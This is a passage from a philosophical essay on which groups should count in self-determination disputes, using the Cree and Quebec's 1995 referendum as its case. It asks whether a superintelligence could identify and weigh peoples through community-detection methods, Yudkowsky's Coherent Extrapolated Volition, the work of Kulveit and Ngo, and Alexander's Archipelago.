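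Kukathas replies that people who would lose a great deal by leaving are still free to leave, just as someone can be free to quit a very well-paid job. This defends calling them free, but it doesn't make the freedom to leave a good safeguard, because leaders have little reason to treat members better if those members have too much to lose by going. A law that gave each departing member some money or a share of the property would help, but an outside authority would then have to govern the group's property, which Kukathas wanted to avoid. Even the bare right to leave requires someone outside the group to stop it from holding people against their will, so his proposal also has a higher level of authority, though a small one.

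Leaving would not have solved the problem for either woman who took legal action. Martinez wanted her children to be able to stay in the Pueblo, and Lovelace wanted to go home to Tobique.

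## Whether a superintelligence could find a stopping point

The people who applied stopping rules in past disputes usually knew too little or had a stake in the answer. The Irish boundary commissioners proposed a new border without a vote by the people it would affect, and Ethiopia's governments redrew the units that could ask for a vote. A superintelligence could know much more and might want no land for itself. No such system exists, so any claim about what one could do is an inference. If developers told a superintelligence to respect collective selves at every scale, it would have to identify them and decide how much each one counts.

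### Finding the groups

A population of *n* people contains 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, because each person can be in or out of a group and the empty group doesn't count. The four districts in the example of the 100 voters could combine in 15 ways. The 100 voters themselves could form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ groups, and for the 12,000 Cree of 1995 the number has more than 3,600 digits. No computer could list that many groups, and nearly all of them are as meaningless as Margalit and Raz's people whose surnames begin with "g" and end with "e", so the system needs a criterion for choosing among them.

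In 2011, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit described an agent as something that has a view of how the world is, has aims for how it should be, and acts on that view to pursue those aims. In their account, a group is an agent if its members are organized so that the group does all this with reasonable consistency.

That is harder for a group than for a person. Suppose three councillors agree that their valley should join a new state only if the state would both honor the valley's treaty and keep its roads open:

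| | Would honor the treaty | Would keep the roads open | Should the valley join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority rejects the conclusion. The council could vote only on the conditions and accept what follows, but then the valley would join even though two of the three councillors think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view can differ from that of most of its members, so a well-organized group is an agent in its own right.

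The Cree of 1995 fit List and Pettit's account of group agency well, with a Grand Council, a commission and a decision that held for everyone. A political party and a power company also fit it. French speakers in Alberta don't, because no body decides for them, and neither would a people whose institutions a colonial government had destroyed. List and Pettit were explaining what makes a group an agent, not what makes it a people, and they hold that groups should have rights only where this serves individuals. Their account fails as a stopping rule because a village, a nation, a province and a country can all satisfy it.

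The system could instead look at whom people deal with, which works even for groups without institutions. Researchers describe these ties as a network, with a point for each person and a link for each relationship. They then look for communities, which are sets of people with many links among themselves and few to others. David Copp's theory gives a right of secession to populations that share one social network, so it needs a method of this kind.

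A widely used method relies on modularity, a score introduced by Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan. For each proposed community, one takes the share of all links that fall inside it and subtracts the share that chance would put there:

*l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)²

Here *l* is the number of links inside the community, *d* is the sum of its members' contacts, and *L* is the number of links in the whole network. The best division has the highest total.

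In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) found that this method can miss small communities even when their boundaries are obvious. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) illustrates the problem with tight clusters joined by single links. An example is a ring of five-person villages, with one friendship joining each village to the next. Everyone within a village knows everyone else, which makes ten links per village.

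| Villages | Links in the whole ring | Score with each village separate | Score with neighboring villages paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 330 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The method keeps the villages separate when there are 10 but pairs them when there are 30, although each village has exactly the same ties in both rings. This happens because the method compares the friendships between villages with the number expected by chance. In the small ring, chance would produce about 2.2 friendships between any two villages, so a single one is weak evidence of a connection. In the large ring, chance would produce only 0.7, so a single friendship looks like a real connection.

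Neither paper is about peoples, but the limit could matter for them. According to *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015), the method can't pick out a community with fewer than √(*L*/2) links inside it, where *L* is the number of links in the whole network. If everyone has 100 contacts and the Cree mostly know one another, the 12,000 Cree have nearly 600,000 links among themselves. In a network of Quebec's seven million people, the limit is about 13,000 links, so the Cree stand out easily. In a network of the world's eight billion people, it is about 450,000, and the Cree only just clear it. A single Cree community of 1,300 people, with at most 65,000 links, would clear the Quebec limit but not the world one. The 100 contacts are an assumption, but the calculation suggests that a system looking at the whole world could overlook a group that a provincial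 office would notice.

Modularity maximization can be adjusted to look for smaller or larger communities. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed that one setting merges small communities while another splits large ones. No setting avoids both errors if community sizes vary widely, as they usually do in real networks (*Community detection in graphs*, 2009). Quebecers, for example, outnumbered the Cree by almost 600 to one. But Lancichinetti and Fortunato add that other methods easily find communities that this one misses, so this flaw in one method doesn't show that peoples have no natural size.

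*Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) defines a natural community as any set of people with a positive score, and calls it minimal if it contains no smaller natural community. This definition was a tool for testing methods. As a stopping rule for self-determination, it would stop at groups that are far too small. In the ring of ten villages, two friends with no contacts outside their village qualify, because 1/110 − (8/220)² is greater than zero.

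A superintelligence might invent a better method for finding communities in a network, but Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) proved in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that no method can uniquely identify the true communities from the links alone, because different sets of communities can produce the same network. They also proved that no method is best for every possible task. Researchers often check their results against known labels, such as people's occupations or where they live, but the paper shows that these labels are not the true communities either.

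The proofs are compatible with peoples being real and with some divisions being better than others. The second proof covers all possible tasks, including many that human societies never produce, so a method suited to real societies could still work well on most of those societies. Peel still regards community detection as a powerful tool. A superintelligence could also use information beyond the network's links, for instance by asking people which groups they belong to.

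A superintelligence would still have to assume what kind of group it was looking for. In northern Quebec, the Cree might appear to be a separate group based on marriages, but part of a larger group with their non-Cree neighbors based on jobs and trade. Even a perfect map of these ties could contain communities within communities, so the system would need a further reason to stop at one level.

### Weighing the groups

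Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) avoids weighing groups by starting from individuals. It suggests that a superintelligence should first act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The superintelligence would model what each person would want under those conditions and act where the results agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also thought that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about.

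In Yudkowsky's proposal, peoples matter only through their members' wishes. That might have been enough for the Cree in 1995, because they were nearly unanimous against Quebec's secession while Quebecers were almost evenly divided, and the proposal requires more agreement to bring about a change, such as a new border, than to prevent one. But this caution favors whichever state is already there, as the Cree claim of a right to stay in Canada did. Yudkowsky also changed his mind about these rules while writing the essay and decided that they did not have to be part of the starting design.

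He refused to write protections for minorities into that design. He wrote that if 80% of humanity agreed among themselves, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility" but thought that ruling it out would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three of them wrong. When a questioner objected, he asked whether they wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over everyone else. The questioner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves." The Cree made the same distinction when they voted only on their own future and left Quebec's to Quebecers.

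Yudkowsky replied that a collective can later decide to let each person rule themselves, but people who each hold a veto can never agree to become a collective again. He therefore wanted to start with the collective. This is a good argument about keeping options open, but he overlooks that a small people may not recover from being overruled. If the majority's first decision dissolved Cree institutions, a later change of mind might come too late to restore them.

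Other researchers would include groups in the theory itself. Jan Kulveit, interviewed in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), studies systems made up of humans and AIs. His *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) starts from the fact that agents often consist of other agents, as states consist of citizens. He wants a mathematical theory that describes every level with the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract does not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. He also wants his theory to cover conflicts between levels, including those in which the larger agent gains power at the expense of the smaller ones inside it.

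Kulveit borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to tell an agent from a crowd. A group passes if attributing beliefs and goals to it as a whole helps predict what it will do. Kulveit says he does not yet have a satisfactory answer to what makes a group a real agent. Quebec, the Cree nation and many Cree villages would probably all pass the test, and the result can depend on what one is trying to explain. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the example of a company run entirely by AI systems, which can be aligned and misaligned at the same time, depending on what kind of agent one takes it to be.

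Kulveit hopes the theory could eventually express what it means for a larger agent to be kind to the smaller ones inside it. That would help describe how Quebec ought to treat the Cree, but it wouldn't settle who decides, which was Coon Come's main concern.

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who left OpenAI, also wants a theory that works at every scale, from the parts of a mind to civilizations. He argues that adding up preferences is a poor way to combine agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and merge into a single agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their preferences. Whoever has more weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it. In either case, nothing protects either of them after the merger.

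Ngo proposes that Alice and Bob instead agree on a procedure, such as one cutting the cake and the other choosing a piece. A critic replied that both would gain on average from giving everything to whoever needs fewer resources. Ngo answered that each would then have a reason to lie about how much they need, and the loser would have a reason to break the deal. A superintelligence might catch the lies, but the loser would still want to break the deal. The Cree case is similar, because a treaty and a second government protected the Cree inside Quebec in a way that a share of the total vote could not.

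His theory doesn't identify the right groups, though. Ngo treats a part of an agent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that roughly fit together. A closer required fit gives smaller parts. The required fit is much like the adjustable setting in the network methods, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one value. For disagreements about goals inside an agent, Ngo points to a lottery in which one randomly drawn ballot decides, but someone would first have to decide which ballots to draw from. If Quebec had used such a lottery in 1995, independence would have had a 49.42% chance with ballots from the whole province. With only the ballots from the Cree's own vote, their consent to leaving Canada would have had a chance of less than 4%.

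Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an overview that includes Ngo's and Kulveit's work, estimates that the equivalent of only five to ten people work on these questions full time.

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a political arrangement instead of a theory of agents. In Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), he imagined a wizard who reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any like-minded group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Each colony makes its own rules, while a central government does only a few things:

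- It stops colonies from attacking one another.
- It stops harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions.
- It protects colonies from media they don't want.
- It gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket out, and punishes any colony that tries to hold people back.
- It teaches every child about the other colonies and how to reach them.

This ends the regress at the individual, as Chandran Kukathas's right to leave does, but it protects children much more strongly. Dissenters with enough support can also get a ship and settle an empty island, so a split never takes land from anyone. A superintelligence might be well suited to be the central government, since it could protect everyone's right to leave without taking sides among the colonies.

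Alexander doubted that the idea was practical. He noted that Americans can already move to Canada or another state, but few do so for political reasons because they have homes, jobs and families. He also pointed out that the real world has no large unsettled frontier. This is the main difficulty for the Cree, since they wanted to keep the land they already lived on. A comment under *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star* treats the secession of California or Texas as a step toward Alexander's world. But an independent Texas would include people who wanted to remain American, and no central government above it would guarantee them a way out.

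In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect people to go on disagreeing. They compare society to a quilt, whose patches can differ as long as the stitching holds. Norms vary from one context to another, but people can study which ways of learning, adapting and resolving conflicts work. The authors mainly want to keep conflicts from getting out of control. The agreement on moose hunting in northern Quebec fits this approach, because the Cree and their neighbors did not have to settle whose land it was.

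The approach is less helpful when a province secedes, because some government's courts and police must have authority the next day. A quilt's patches also lie side by side, whereas the Cree live inside Quebec. And a system that cared mainly about preventing unrest might favor whichever side could cause more of it, and a people of 12,000 would seldom be that side.

### What a superintelligence would change about the stopping rules

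The stopping rules differ in how much they depend on information, money or judgment. The entries in this table are inferences from how each rule works, since nobody has tried any of the rules with a superintelligence.

| Stopping rule | What the system could improve | What would remain to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of treaty holders | Finding and consulting every signatory, including those outside the province | Whether a refusal blocks secession |
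| Inherited boundaries | Drawing alternatives that leave fewer dissenters | Whether a better line is worth reopening the old one |
| Votes in smaller areas | Detecting voters who moved in to change the result | Which unit is the lowest |
| Serious injustice | Finding and checking evidence of old wrongs | How old a wrong may be |
| Shared culture | Comparing how people actually live | What to do when two peoples qualify for the same land |
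| Ability to govern | Running courts and offices at low cost | How much dependence on the system is compatible with self-government |
| Divided authority | Coordinating many governments in one place | Who settles conflicts between them |

A superintelligence would most weaken the rule that a people must be able to govern itself. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, the best size for a state is proportional to the square root of the cost of government. Suppose the best size today were 12,000 people. For it to fall to 1,300, the cost would have to fall about 85-fold, and for it to fall to a household of four, about nine million-fold. If the model is right about how size and cost are related, cheaper government would make single villages practical as states long before single families.

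Size has advantages besides lower costs. Sarah Constantin (2014), in *Exit Voice and Empire*, points to the common roads, laws and measures that empires spread, and argues that such advantages give people a reason to try to change a large organization instead of leaving it. AI translation and administration might reduce some of these advantages, but a common market or common law is useful because many people share it.

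If every village relied on the same AI for its judges, tax office and police, all of them would pass the test of viability on paper, but whoever controlled the AI could make any of them fail by withdrawing it. Iris Marion Young argued that a people can be dominated by a neighbor that never interferes, and the villages' dependence on the AI would be an extreme case. A village would be safer if it could choose among several providers or run the system itself.

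A superintelligence would probably help most by considering all claims together, comparing whole maps instead of single secessions. If governments judge viability one claim at a time, the outcome depends on who asks first. A superintelligence could also ask voters what they would prefer under each map, which no ordinary ballot does, and so find the people in district A who want independence only if district D joins them.

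Sometimes, however, there is no map that everyone would leave alone. Suppose A wants to leave only if D leaves, and D, which fears being governed by A, wants to leave only if A stays:

| District A | District D | Who wants to change |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Leaves | D, because A has left |
| Leaves | Stays | A, because D has stayed |
| Stays | Leaves | A, because D has left |
| Stays | Stays | D, because A has stayed |

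Every outcome gives one district a reason to change its choice. More computing power would not help, because no stable outcome exists. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for a similar problem in one person, who would not want a banana after getting one but would complain about not getting one. He thought an early system facing too much muddle should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. In a border dispute, leaving the problem open keeps the existing border, so the government that already holds the land keeps it.

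One argument for keeping inherited boundaries is that any answer is better than none, but it becomes weaker if a superintelligence can easily find a good answer. Still, anyone can check where a provincial boundary runs, whereas few people could check a superintelligence's reasons for moving it. Two sides that didn't trust the system might therefore prefer the old line, even if both knew it was a bad one.

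### Whether choosing who counts is still deference

If Quebec votes to leave Canada and the Cree vote to stay, a system told to defer to peoples' choices can't defer to both. Whichever choice it follows, it has decided which group had the right to choose, which was the point in dispute. As Yudkowsky wrote of his own proposal, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Doing nothing also affects the outcome, because it leaves the matter to whoever is stronger.

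Yudkowsky answered part of this worry on a mailing list in 2004. He wrote that if the system worked correctly, starting it would be how humanity acted on its own will, including any wish to replace the system. Humanity's collective will would not be something outside the system that it tried to satisfy. This answer is more persuasive for humanity as a whole than for a people within it. A nation outvoted by the rest of the world would experience the result as somebody else's will, and could not easily check whether the system was working correctly.

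The system could defer more to people by applying rules they had agreed on beforehand. A machine could have administered Bern's rules for the Jura votes without choosing among peoples. But somebody has to write the rules, and in the Jura the government that stood to lose land wrote them. A more modest system would only advise. It could publish how many dissenters each border would leave and which groups it had found under which assumptions, and let the parties negotiate. That would respect their choices better, but it would not end the regress if they failed to agree.

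Another reply is that the system has a non-arbitrary place to stop, the individual person. Individuals feel the effects of a decision, and a border can't divide them. They also don't overlap, whereas groups do. One person can belong to the Cree, to Quebec and to a church at once. Counting individuals therefore counts nobody twice, which would be hard to avoid if every group had a say.

The boundaries of the individual are not perfectly sharp. Yudkowsky asked how a designer would treat infants or people with Alzheimer's disease, whose wishes might not include the care that others think they need. Kulveit thinks it often makes sense to see a human mind as made up of parts, some of which the whole person may suppress. Hidden Structures' *Notes on Compositional Agency*, discussing the biologist Michael Levin, goes further and suggests that there is no strict line between agents and non-agents,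 so each system consists of parts only slightly less agent-like than itself. These unclear boundaries call for care, but they don't make a person as arbitrary a unit as a province, because parts of a mind don't live apart, sign treaties or ask to join another mind.

The reply is therefore a good one, but it settles only whom the system should listen to. Its supporters also need a way to choose whose wishes to count together when people want different governments for the same land. If the system added up everyone's wishes, seven million Quebecers would outnumber 12,000 Cree. A system that listened to each of the Cree in 1995 would also have learned that most of them wanted to decide as a people. To honor that wish, it would have to let a group decide after all, and a Cree village that disagreed could then ask to decide for itself.
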